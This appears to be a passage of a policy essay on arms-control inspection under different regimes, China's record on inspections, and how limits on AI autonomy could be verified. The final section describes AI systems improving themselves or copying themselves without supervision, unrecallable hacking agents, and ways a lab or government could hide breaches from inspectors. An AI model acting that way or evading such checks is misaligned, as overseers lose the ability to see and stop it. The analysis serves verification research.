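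American officials have also acted as if they feared inspection. In 1987 they gave up their demand for "anywhere, anytime" inspection when they considered what Soviet inspectors might see. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997, gives a party no right to refuse a challenge inspection. But the law Congress passed in October 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples out of the country for analysis. Iraq broke with UNSCOM that same month, while the United States was insisting on unrestricted access to Saddam's palaces.

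No president had to use the law's power to refuse an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, because no party demanded a challenge inspection of any country. The United States has also allowed many routine inspections of its chemical industry, and inspectors watched it destroy its stockpile. Still, Congress reserved the right to turn inspectors away from the places a suspicious rival would most want to see.

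In July 2001 the United States rejected outright a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention had no inspectors, and negotiators in Geneva had spent six years on the draft, which would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and accept visits. The American delegate, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve confidence that other countries were complying and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In terms of the transparency-security trade-off, the United States judged that the protocol would reveal too much and still be too weak to detect cheating.

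Six weeks later the New York Times revealed some of those secrets. American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, assembled a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Officials described this work as defensive research, meant to show what an enemy could do. Some foreign governments and American experts doubted that the convention allowed it. The officials therefore had reason to avoid visits even if they believed they were complying. The episode also gives Dewey some support, since the press exposed the projects, but parts of the work had by then gone on for several years.

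Most other democracies did not share the American position. European Union members supported the protocol, although several had large drug companies and defence laboratories of their own. China and Iran objected to parts of the draft for other reasons, mostly to do with trade. The refusal is therefore better evidence of how a leading military power with an unusually large secret research programme behaves than of how democracies behave.

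Brazil is a democracy, and it has been protective of its nuclear technology. In 2004 it put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant so that IAEA inspectors could not see how they were built. The two sides settled on a procedure that let inspectors check the uranium without a full view of the machines. Brazil has also long declined the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to information and places than its ordinary inspections do. Israel, also a democracy, signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 but has never ratified it.

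Britain in the 1930s was hiding empty stores, the United States in 2001 was hiding research that might look illegal, and Brazil was hiding a design with commercial value. Nothing suggests that a leader in any of these cases feared inspectors would help someone seize power. An elected minister may well fear embarrassment, which may lose him an election, but he can expect to survive.

### What Libya and Iran got for opening up

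Muammar Gaddafi had ruled Libya for 34 years when he gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. In October, during the talks, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi then let British and American experts in, and within weeks they had flown the most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee.

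In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. Gaddafi also gained some protection from Libyan opponents. Papers that Human Rights Watch found in Tripoli in 2011 show that by 2004 the CIA and Britain's foreign intelligence service were helping his security service capture them abroad. Unlike Saddam, who had to admit inspectors from a country that was plotting against him, Gaddafi admitted inspectors from countries that were handing over his enemies. Much of the Libyan nuclear equipment was also still in crates, so the experts could remove it without going near the people who guarded him.

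The bargain lasted about seven years. In 2011 NATO aircraft intervened in a Libyan uprising, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. There is no sign that the inspections of 2004 helped the rebels or NATO, and Libya had been far from having a working bomb. But no Western promise from 2003 protected Gaddafi once his own people rose against him, and other rulers noticed. Even before his death, North Korea's foreign ministry had said that Libya's disarmament was a trick to prepare for invasion. Gaddafi had not been entirely honest either, since the new government found chemical shells that he had never declared.

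Iran's agreement of July 2015 with the United States and five other powers was more detailed. Iran cut its installed centrifuges by about two thirds, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and let the IAEA monitor the whole chain from uranium mines to enrichment plants. In exchange, the other side lifted nuclear-related sanctions. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had ruled out inspections of military sites and interviews with nuclear scientists. Assassins had killed four nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, so he had a practical reason to hide the others' identities from foreigners. At Parchin, a military base where the IAEA suspected past weapons work, Iranian technicians took the samples themselves while the agency monitored them.

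The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and ended inspectors' additional access in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.

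Inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026), which quotes the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, calling access "Iran's legal obligation". Iran answered in September that routine inspection under attack was "materially impracticable", according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, the state broadcaster. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

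Iran still allows some inspections, but in the latest quarter inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station, which the attacks had not damaged, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The report also mentions Iran's complaint that the United States is offering a reward for nuclear information. Anyone who had been inside the bombed sites, presumably including an inspector, could try to claim the reward.

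Iranian officials have also accused the IAEA of passing inspection data to the countries that attacked, but the charge remains unproven. Israel and the United States did attack sites that inspectors had visited for years, just after the agency's board had published its finding against Iran. But they had other ways to find their targets. Western leaders revealed the underground plant at Fordow in 2009, before any inspector had been there, and Israeli agents stole much of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. An inspector could still have added useful detail about the layout of a building, and outsiders might never know.

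The refusal alone does not show that Iran is hiding anything, since a government that expected more bombing would also keep inspectors away. But before the first attack Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and the IAEA cannot say where all of it is now.

### What counting states can show

Individual cases can show that both democratic and authoritarian governments refuse inspectors, but not how much more often authoritarian ones do. Measuring that difference requires statistics, and there is little statistical work on the question. Vaynman's regressions on political upheaval and arms control come closest, but they do not estimate the difference.

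Treaty membership is weak evidence of whether authoritarian governments fear inspection more than other governments do. By 2024 all but four members of the United Nations had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, including nearly every dictatorship. The four were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Three of them are authoritarian, but four countries are too few to estimate the effect of regime type, and three of the four have also faced a hostile neighbour for decades.

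More than 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force and several dozen have not, but a simple comparison of democracies and dictatorships on this record would mostly show which countries had something to expose. Most of the states that accepted it have no reactors or enrichment plants, so inspectors have little to look at. A dictatorship without a nuclear industry gives up almost nothing by signing, while Brazil, a democracy that has one, would give up a good deal.

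A useful study would compare governments with similar facilities and similar enemies, and measure how much access they allowed rather than whether they signed an agreement. It would also need to include the inspections that nobody proposed because everyone expected a refusal. Coe and Vaynman chose cases that varied in period, weapons and the states involved, which was sensible for testing whether the trade-off exists. But a few selected cases cannot show how common the trade-off is under each form of government.

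### The part that regime type plays

Foreign hostility explains when governments accept or refuse inspection better than regime type does. Iran accepted the IAEA's inspectors in 2015 and has kept them out of its most important sites since June 2025, after two attacks and a broken agreement. It was authoritarian throughout, so its form of government cannot explain the change. Saddam Hussein readmitted inspectors to Iraq in 2002 for a similar reason, when the threat from abroad became greater than the threat of a coup.

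The fear of exposing weakness does not depend much on regime type either. British ministers, Khrushchev and Saddam all worried that inspectors would show a foreign government how little they had. Regime type does have some effect, because a dictatorship can keep such a secret for longer, but nobody has measured the size of this effect.

Where secrets are kept is partly the ruler's choice. Saddam had his bodyguards hide weapons documents because he trusted them more than anyone else, and a ruler who fears his own army is likely to do the same. Democracies also put sensitive work in places that are hard to inspect, as the American germ research shows, but they don't need to entrust it to the people who keep the leader in power.

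Of the motives for resisting inspection in these cases, only fear for the ruler's survival is peculiar to authoritarian rule. The evidence for it comes mostly from Iraq, where a foreign power was trying to overthrow the ruler and inspectors had to look inside the organisation that protected him. Neither condition held in Libya in 2003, and a dictator of the same kind let American and British experts remove his weapons programme. If an inspection does not involve the ruler's guards and the inspecting country is not trying to overthrow him, an authoritarian government can be expected to resist for much the same reasons as a democracy would, though probably more strongly, because it has hidden more.

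## China's position on military transparency and inspection

By the end of 2024, international inspectors had visited Chinese sites 701 times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than in any other country, but no foreign inspector has ever counted a Chinese nuclear warhead. The Chinese government defends its nuclear secrecy with a published doctrine, which only partly explains which inspections it has accepted and refused.

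### Openness about intentions

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, says that each nuclear state should decide for itself how open to be, in light of its own security. It says that at present "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance", and describes China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical form of transparency. It also asks for human control over AI weapons, again without proposing any inspection.

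The office also listed what China had published since 1995, including two earlier white papers on arms control, ten on defence and six reports under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. None gives the number of Chinese warheads, whereas the United States has disclosed that it had 3,748 in September 2023. Li and Zhao (2016), two Chinese scholars who worked at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought China had become more open about its nuclear policy but needed to organise this openness more systematically.

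Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that transparency favours the stronger side. The United States can safely publish its total number of nuclear warheads because nobody could destroy all its submarines at sea. Publishing China's total would help an enemy judge whether a first strike could work.

Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020) proposed in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* that China and the United States both declare an end to producing nuclear material for weapons and tell each other confidentially how much they hold. They conceded that the United States would benefit more, since it had stopped production long ago and had material to spare, and that China would need something else in return.

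But secrecy has disadvantages for the weaker side too. In 2011 an American academic, Phillip Karber, suggested that China might be hiding as many as 3,000 warheads in tunnels. Most specialists thought the true number was a few hundred. China could have discredited such estimates by publishing a figure. Khrushchev's secrecy had contributed to similar exaggerations about a missile gap.

### Does a larger force still need secrecy?

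Secrecy can protect a small nuclear force because an attacker has to destroy nearly all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 20 missiles and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one it has located. If the attacker has located all 20, the chance that none survives is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. If five are hidden, at least five are certain to survive. Even the total number of missiles is sensitive, because an attacker who knows it can work out whether any are still hidden.

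If a country has 300 missiles and the attacker has located all of them, the attacker can expect 15 to survive, and the chance of destroying every one is about one in five million. This assumes that each strike succeeds or fails independently and that the attacker has enough weapons. A larger force depends less on keeping its total secret. A government can publish that total without revealing the locations of its mobile missiles and submarines, which remain sensitive.

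China's nuclear force has grown quickly. When Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar, argued against three-way nuclear talks, he cited an estimate of about 290 Chinese warheads, compared with 3,800 for the United States and 4,350 for Russia. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 at the end of 2024 and expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts, which the government had not announced. The 2025 white paper was China's first statement of nuclear policy since the expansion became public, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*. The white paper still described the force as the minimum that national security required.

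A Chinese official could reply that 15 surviving missiles might not be enough to get through missile defences. The white paper objects to Golden Dome, the American plan for a global missile defence system. Missile defence gives China a serious reason to want more missiles, but a weaker reason to hide how many it has.

### What a no-first-use pledge tells others

Inspectors cannot check a promise about what a leader will do in a future crisis. A government that planned to strike first would also have reason to promise not to, so the promise alone should hardly change a rival's estimate of the risk. The Soviet Union pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and Russia abandoned that pledge in 1993.

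China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is more credible when its forces are consistent with it. For decades the pledge was believable mainly because China had few missiles and kept its warheads off alert, so a first strike on the United States would have been close to suicidal. That evidence is now weaker. According to the white paper, China is improving its early warning and "rapid response", which would let it launch missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them. This is compatible with the pledge, but outsiders cannot easily tell a force that can retaliate quickly from one that can strike first. Acton and colleagues add that China's early-warning system might mistake an American missile test for an attack, in which case China could start a nuclear war while believing it had kept its pledge.

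The no-first-use pledge still has some value because it may shape how officers train, and China would lose support abroad if it broke the pledge. In 1994 China also offered the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty in which all five would make the same promise. China could make its pledge easier to believe by storing warheads apart from missiles and letting outsiders verify this at a few bases, but the white paper proposes no such measures.

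### Inspections China has accepted

Of the 701 chemical inspections, 508 were at civilian industrial sites. The total mostly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, since China has declared more industrial facilities than any other party. Many of the remaining inspections probably concerned shells that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War, which China wants inspectors to see. Still, China has let foreigners into hundreds of working factories over more than 25 years. While the convention was being negotiated, China was among the states that worried that challenge inspections could be misused.

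China also signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998. It took effect in 2002, before that of any other recognised nuclear-weapon state. The protocol demands less of China than such protocols demand of states without nuclear weapons, which accept wider access so that the agency can look for secret bomb programmes. Because China is allowed to have nuclear weapons, its protocol mainly requires reports on its nuclear trade and joint work with states that are not allowed to have them. These reports help the agency detect secret programmes elsewhere, but the protocol does not open China's weapons plants to inspectors. The American protocol is also limited, since it lets the United States exclude anything that touches national security.

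The border agreements are better evidence, because they involve the army. In 1996 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to exchange military information about their border areas and invite one another to observe exercises. In the United Nations text, they renounce "unilateral military superiority". A second agreement, in April 1997, limited forces within 100 kilometres of the old Soviet-Chinese border and provided for inspections. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997), negotiations for the second agreement took about seven years.

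The inspections were still taking place in August 2017, when China and a joint team from the other four countries inspected each other's border forces, according to China Daily's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017). The five governments were scheduling more mutual inspections in 2025, and the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan said that troop levels remained below the limits (Central Asian Light's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting*).

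The People's Liberation Army admits foreign officers to some of its units under an agreement with neighbouring countries. China and these neighbours were settling an old dispute, both sides accepted the same limits, and the troops concerned had little to do with China's nuclear forces or Taiwan. The parties published few details at the time, so China could be open with its neighbours without being open with everyone else. This suited a government that controls what its own public learns about the army.

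### The search of the Yinhe

In July 1993 American intelligence alleged that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, both ingredients for chemical weapons, to Iran. In an interview excerpted in *Spy vs Spy* (Van Heijst, 2018), John Tkacik, then a senior China analyst at the State Department, remembered that his colleagues thought the information was "solid gold".

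American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe for weeks. Chinese officials replied that they had checked and that there were no such chemicals on board. President Jiang Zemin repeated this to visiting American congressmen, and China offered to have the cargo examined at Dubai, according to The Independent. Tkacik remembered Chinese officials also protesting that the Yinhe was a sovereign ship and that they had given their word.

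The two governments finally agreed to a search at Dammam, Saudi Arabia, led by Saudi officials with Chinese and American teams present. The Americans went straight to the suspect container and found toys and ballpoint pens. The searchers then went through the rest of the ship. The State Department admitted that the 600 containers held no evidence of the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

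China demanded a public apology and compensation, and accused the United States of behaving like a "self-styled world cop" (Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*). The United States did not apologise. The official magazine Outlook wrote that Washington's accusation was not an isolated incident and reflected the fixed ideas of some Americans, and that they should treat China as a partner (South China Morning Post's *Washington told to learn from Yinhe*). Later Chinese accounts often say that the Americans cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and cite the affair as a reason for building China's own system, BeiDou.

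Some Americans suspected a trap. The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* reports that James Lilley, a former ambassador to China, said the United States "fell right into their trap". Tkacik never found out whether someone had planted the story or the intelligence was wrong. Chinese suppliers did sell such chemicals to Iran on other occasions, so it was reasonable to suspect China even though this accusation was unfounded.

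Tkacik said that Chinese officials brought up the Yinhe for years whenever Americans presented intelligence about weapons sales. They had a point, because a state cannot easily rebut evidence that its accuser refuses to show. But the search also cleared China of an American accusation that many governments would otherwise have believed.

### The test-ban talks

Four months after the search, negotiators in Geneva began work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would forbid nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty would create an international network of seismic and other stations. If the network or a member state detected something suspicious, an Executive Council of 51 states could order an on-site inspection.

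The United States wanted members to be able to use their own intelligence as grounds for an inspection. China objected that this would favour countries with the best satellites and spies, and could lead to abuse. The Yinhe was a recent example, though China would have had the same reason to object without it. At one stage China proposed adding satellites to the international network, which would have given every member some of the information that only a few could collect themselves.

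China also wanted inspections to require the votes of two thirds of the council, or 34 members. The draft treaty required a simple majority of 26. In August 1996 China and the United States settled on 30. The treaty allows members to use their own technical intelligence if they collected it in accordance with international law. China carried out its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the treaty in September.

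China thus weakened the inspection terms but still accepted a treaty under which foreigners could search its territory. But neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and it cannot take effect until both do. China has meanwhile put monitoring stations into service, including one in Kunming certified in August 2025. In 2026 American officials accused China of resuming nuclear testing, and the two governments discussed the charge quietly at international meetings, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). An on-site inspection might help settle the matter, but nobody has the right to demand one while the treaty is not in force.

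### The origins of COVID-19

A team assembled by the World Health Organization (WHO) visited Wuhan in January and February 2021, a year after the first known outbreak of COVID-19 there. It worked with Chinese scientists and judged a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely". The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had found it hard to obtain raw data and that the possibility of a laboratory leak needed further investigation.

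In July 2021 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's director-general, proposed a second phase of the investigation into the origins of covid-19, which would include audits of laboratories and markets in Wuhan. China rejected it within a week. Zeng Yixin, a deputy health minister, said that the plan showed arrogance towards science. Chinese diplomats then said that if the WHO wanted to pursue the theory of a laboratory leak, it should investigate Fort Detrick, an American army laboratory in Maryland. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source. The group could not rule out a leak because China had not supplied information it had requested, including early virus sequences and details of laboratory safety.

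The request resembled a weapons inspection in that outsiders wanted to examine a sensitive laboratory and its records. China's relative military strength played no part in its refusal. The lack of reciprocity may have mattered, since nobody proposed to audit American laboratories on the same terms. Chinese leaders also had political reasons to refuse. A finding against a Chinese laboratory would have damaged the party's claim to have handled the epidemic well, and the records might have shown what officials knew in the first weeks and whom they silenced. The refusal does not show that a leak occurred, because a government hiding only early mistakes could also have refused.

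The white paper supports a legally binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention "with an effective verification mechanism". China risks little by supporting one in principle while no draft is close to adoption. The WHO's request, by contrast, concerned specific laboratories in one city.

### Nuclear talks up to the end of 2026

In 2020 the United States invited China to three-way nuclear talks with Russia, and China declined. Fu Cong, then China's senior arms control official, said that China would gladly take part as soon as the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. American and Chinese officials held a bilateral meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

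China suspended the talks to pressure the United States, which wanted them, over a different issue. The danger of inspection had little to do with the suspension, since nobody had proposed any inspections.

China also used to publish annual figures for its civilian plutonium but stopped after 2017, at about the time its nuclear build-up began. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, accused a "certain non-nuclear-weapon state" of accumulating plutonium without a credible civilian use (Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026)). He evidently meant Japan, which reports its plutonium every year and keeps it under IAEA inspection.

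China and other governments have also disputed advance notice of missile tests. China told some countries in advance when it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the white paper presents this as a way of building confidence. In July 2026 it test-fired a missile from a submarine. The United States and other governments complained in August that recent Pacific tests had not followed the usual practice for giving notice. A Chinese spokesman accused them of double standards, according to People's Daily's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). Giving notice reveals little about a missile and requires no inspection, so this dispute stems more from China's insistence on deciding for itself what to disclose than from any need to protect its forces.

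At the end of September the White House said that Trump had called for three-way nuclear talks during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. On 15 October the Chinese embassy in Washington said that arms control consultations were possible if the United States created the right conditions, especially by respecting China's key interests (Sputnik's *中国驻美使馆：对与美讨论军控持开放态度，但需美方创造条件* (2026)). The next day Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that asking China to join disarmament negotiations at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible because its forces were not remotely on the scale of America's and Russia's (Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026)). The two statements are compatible if China is willing to talk about nuclear weapons but not to negotiate limits on its own arsenal.

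Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first time the three countries' leaders had all met. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but the text, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no date and does not mention limits, numbers or verification. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

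The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. It is too early to call this a change of policy, since Mao and Li had both restated American responsibility for disarmament a month earlier. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese were offering to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. If he described the conversation accurately, China has put a figure on a demand it had usually left vague.

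In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, written at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sun (2026) expected mutual transparency about nuclear weapons to be difficult in the near term. Sun recommended building on agreed principles instead of rushing into talks on substantive military issues.

### What the accepted inspections have in common

Outside arms control, China has accepted foreign inspections that it had long refused. For more than a decade it did not let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because the papers might contain state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would have expelled such companies from American stock exchanges. Five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced in August 2022 that they would leave New York. Two weeks later China signed an agreement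 on inspections, and by December the American regulator said it had received complete access.

| Check | Same rules for others? | Who checks | What they see | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes | International body | Mostly civilian factories | Accepted |
| Additional Protocol | No, weapon states have lighter terms | International body | Mainly reports on nuclear trade | Accepted |
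| Border forces | Yes | The neighbours | Ordinary army units | Accepted |
| Test ban | Yes | International body | Possibly a nuclear test site | Signed after weakening the terms, not ratified |
| Company audits | No | American regulator | Accounting papers | Refused, then accepted |
| Three-way nuclear limits | Yes, but with unequal arsenals | Not settled | Probably nuclear forces | Refused |
| COVID-19, second phase | No | International body | Laboratories and early records | Refused |

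China accepts inspection more easily when the rules are equal, but it accepted American audit inspectors without gaining a similar right over American companies. Multilateral form seems to matter less than Chinese officials suggest, since they turned away the WHO and admitted the American regulator. Relative strength could explain the nuclear refusals and the arguments over the test ban, but not the refusal over COVID-19.

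The sensitivity of what inspectors would see is the explanation that best fits all seven cases. China accepted checks on factories, border troops and company accounts, but refused checks on its nuclear forces and an inquiry that could embarrass the leadership. The audit case also shows that a large enough reward can persuade China to accept inspections it would otherwise refuse, particularly if the government can first move its most sensitive secrets out of the inspectors' reach. But seven cases are few, and it is easy to call a site sensitive after learning that China closed it.

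None of these inspections would have affected regime security in the narrow sense that applied in Iraq, because nobody asked to inspect the people who guard Xi. The COVID-19 inquiry came closest, because it threatened the party's reputation when the leadership was already worried about public anger over the epidemic.

### A weaker power's strategy or a result of party rule

If China refuses nuclear limits because it is weaker, it should become more willing to accept them as it catches up. Official statements are consistent with this. Mao limited her refusal to the present stage, and the white paper says that all nuclear-weapon states should join disarmament negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The Soviet Union accepted nuclear limits only after it had nearly caught up with the United States.

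China has not said how large its force must become or how small the others must be. Acton and colleagues complained in 2020 that China had not even indicated whether it could benefit from arms control without reductions. Its arsenal has roughly doubled since then, but China publishes no more figures than before. This record gives the argument little support so far, though it does not refute it, because a government may want secrecy most during a build-up.

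The rival view is that party rule produces the secrecy. Perkovich writes in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft, 2024) that Chinese leaders fear the United States may want to limit their military power to bring about regime change. The white paper condemns attempts to start "color revolutions", though in a passage on the internet. In Shenzhen, Xi asked Putin and Trump to respect each country's social system (Xinhua, *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*, 2026). Inspectors might also expose corruption. In 2023 Xi replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. According to press reports of American intelligence, corruption had left some missiles and silos unusable.

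Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that no meaningful limits are possible because China and Russia want a world order that suits their authoritarian outlook and are building up their forces to obtain it. That argument would also have ruled out the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union. Trachtenberg answers that Moscow used agreements for advantage and repeatedly cheated. Moscow did cheat, but the treaty still eliminated the missiles it covered.

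The same party has governed China throughout, so party rule alone cannot explain why China accepted border inspections in 1997 but refused the WHO over COVID-19 in 2021. Tighter control under Xi might explain the difference, but its effect is hard to separate from those of a growing arsenal and worsening relations with the United States over the same years. On the present evidence, military weakness explains China's refusal of nuclear limits reasonably well, while political control better explains its refusal of the WHO.

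The new nuclear dialogue could help show which of the two views is right. China could resume its plutonium reports or agree to notify the United States of missile launches, as it already notifies Russia, without making its missiles easier to destroy. If it refuses even these steps when it has more than 1,000 warheads, weakness will no longer convincingly explain the refusal.

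## Limits on AI autonomy and what a check would expose

China has let foreign inspectors into its chemical factories and border units but has kept them away from its nuclear forces. Whether it would let them check an agreement on AI depends partly on what they would have to look at, which differs from one limit to another. Most of the limits under discussion are of four kinds:

1. *Human decision on force.* No system may launch a nuclear weapon or begin a major attack unless an authorised person has decided on it. A government would breach this rule if it let an early-warning computer send launch orders by itself on detecting incoming missiles.
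2. *Supervised self-improvement.* No AI system may improve itself, build a more capable successor or copy itself to another computer unless a person has approved the step and can follow what happens. A laboratory would breach this rule if it left its AI systems to devise, test and adopt changes to its next model over a weekend with nobody watching.
3. *Training limit.* Nobody may train a model with more than a set amount of compute, or nobody may do so without reporting it. A company would breach the limit by secretly using five times the permitted amount.
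4. *Control over agents in use.* Whoever runs an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, must be able to see what it is doing and stop it. An army would breach this rule if it released a hacking agent into enemy networks with no means of recalling it.

### Human decision on force

Governments find this limit the easiest to declare, because few leaders want a computer to start a nuclear war and because the promises are loosely worded. China, France, Russia, Britain, the United States, India and Pakistan have all endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

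The Pentagon describes a human as "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but the weapon can act without permission. A government could call either arrangement human control. American policy requires a human in the loop for the actions that inform a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden mentions only the decision itself. Under that narrower wording, AI could assess the warning, choose the targets and recommend a strike, leaving the leader a few minutes to approve it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have not yet defined which actions must stay under human oversight.

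Some nuclear-armed governments were less willing to support a demand from other states. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* records that the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it and China abstained.

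This limit may also be the hardest to check. Inspectors of nuclear weapons can measure physical things, but AI offers nothing equivalent, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A drone that waits for an operator's command can look exactly like one that does not, and *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) notes that the difference might be just a setting. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), armed forces would find an inspection of their software much too intrusive, and even if they allowed one, they could load a different version soon afterwards. A government could therefore break the rule in minutes and reverse the change just as quickly before an inspection.

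National technical means can supply some evidence once fighting has started. Kallenborn suggests looking for drones that react faster than a person could, or swarms too large for human operators to direct. Wreckage with no way of receiving remote commands would be strong evidence that a drone had acted alone. For nuclear weapons, such evidence would be nearly worthless because it would arrive after an attack. Before an attack, a state would have to rely on spies or intercepted messages about plans to hand control to machines.

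It is also hard to tell whether the person who formally makes a decision is really making it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An inspector could have confirmed that an officer was at the console, but not that he would question the warning. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that operators may trust an AI system too much to question it. They would prefer states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example one in ten million a year. This would measure safety better, but a rival could not check the calculation without knowing how the whole command system worked.

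To judge whether a human really makes the decision to launch, an inspector would need to watch exercises, read procedures and learn how much time the leader has to decide, who can act in his absence and how orders reach the missiles. An enemy could use the same information to cut the leader off from his weapons. In an autocracy, it would also show which officers could seize those weapons in a coup.

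### Supervised self-improvement

A rule on AI self-improvement has to define supervision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that self-improvement could involve a whole research organisation of AI agents, people and automated tests, not just one program rewriting its own code. The definition must therefore specify how much people are involved and at which points. Otherwise a laboratory could comply by having an employee approve hundreds of changes without reading them.

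Much of this research leaves almost no physical trace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory that wanted to be sure of its results would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find.

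Intelligence agencies can at least watch the researchers who can advance the leading models. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of them at most. An agency could notice if some of them stopped publishing, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American work on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. This method will become less useful as AI systems take over the research, since anyone who has one can copy it and run it in a hidden data centre. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has no reason to exaggerate the difficulty of checking a halt.

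A model's weights can be copied very quickly. A hypothetical model with one terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits a second. The owner can delete the copies only if they know where all of them are. A better training method is even harder to take back, because the people and AI systems that developed it could reproduce it.

To check this limit, inspectors would probably need to read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and training data, along with its staff's instructions to AI systems and the systems' answers. Scher's catalogue of 28 possible measures includes reviews of all of these. Inspectors would have to read some of this material closely, because a log of approvals does not show whether the person who approved a change understood it. Together, these records contain most of what a rival would want to steal.

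### Training limit

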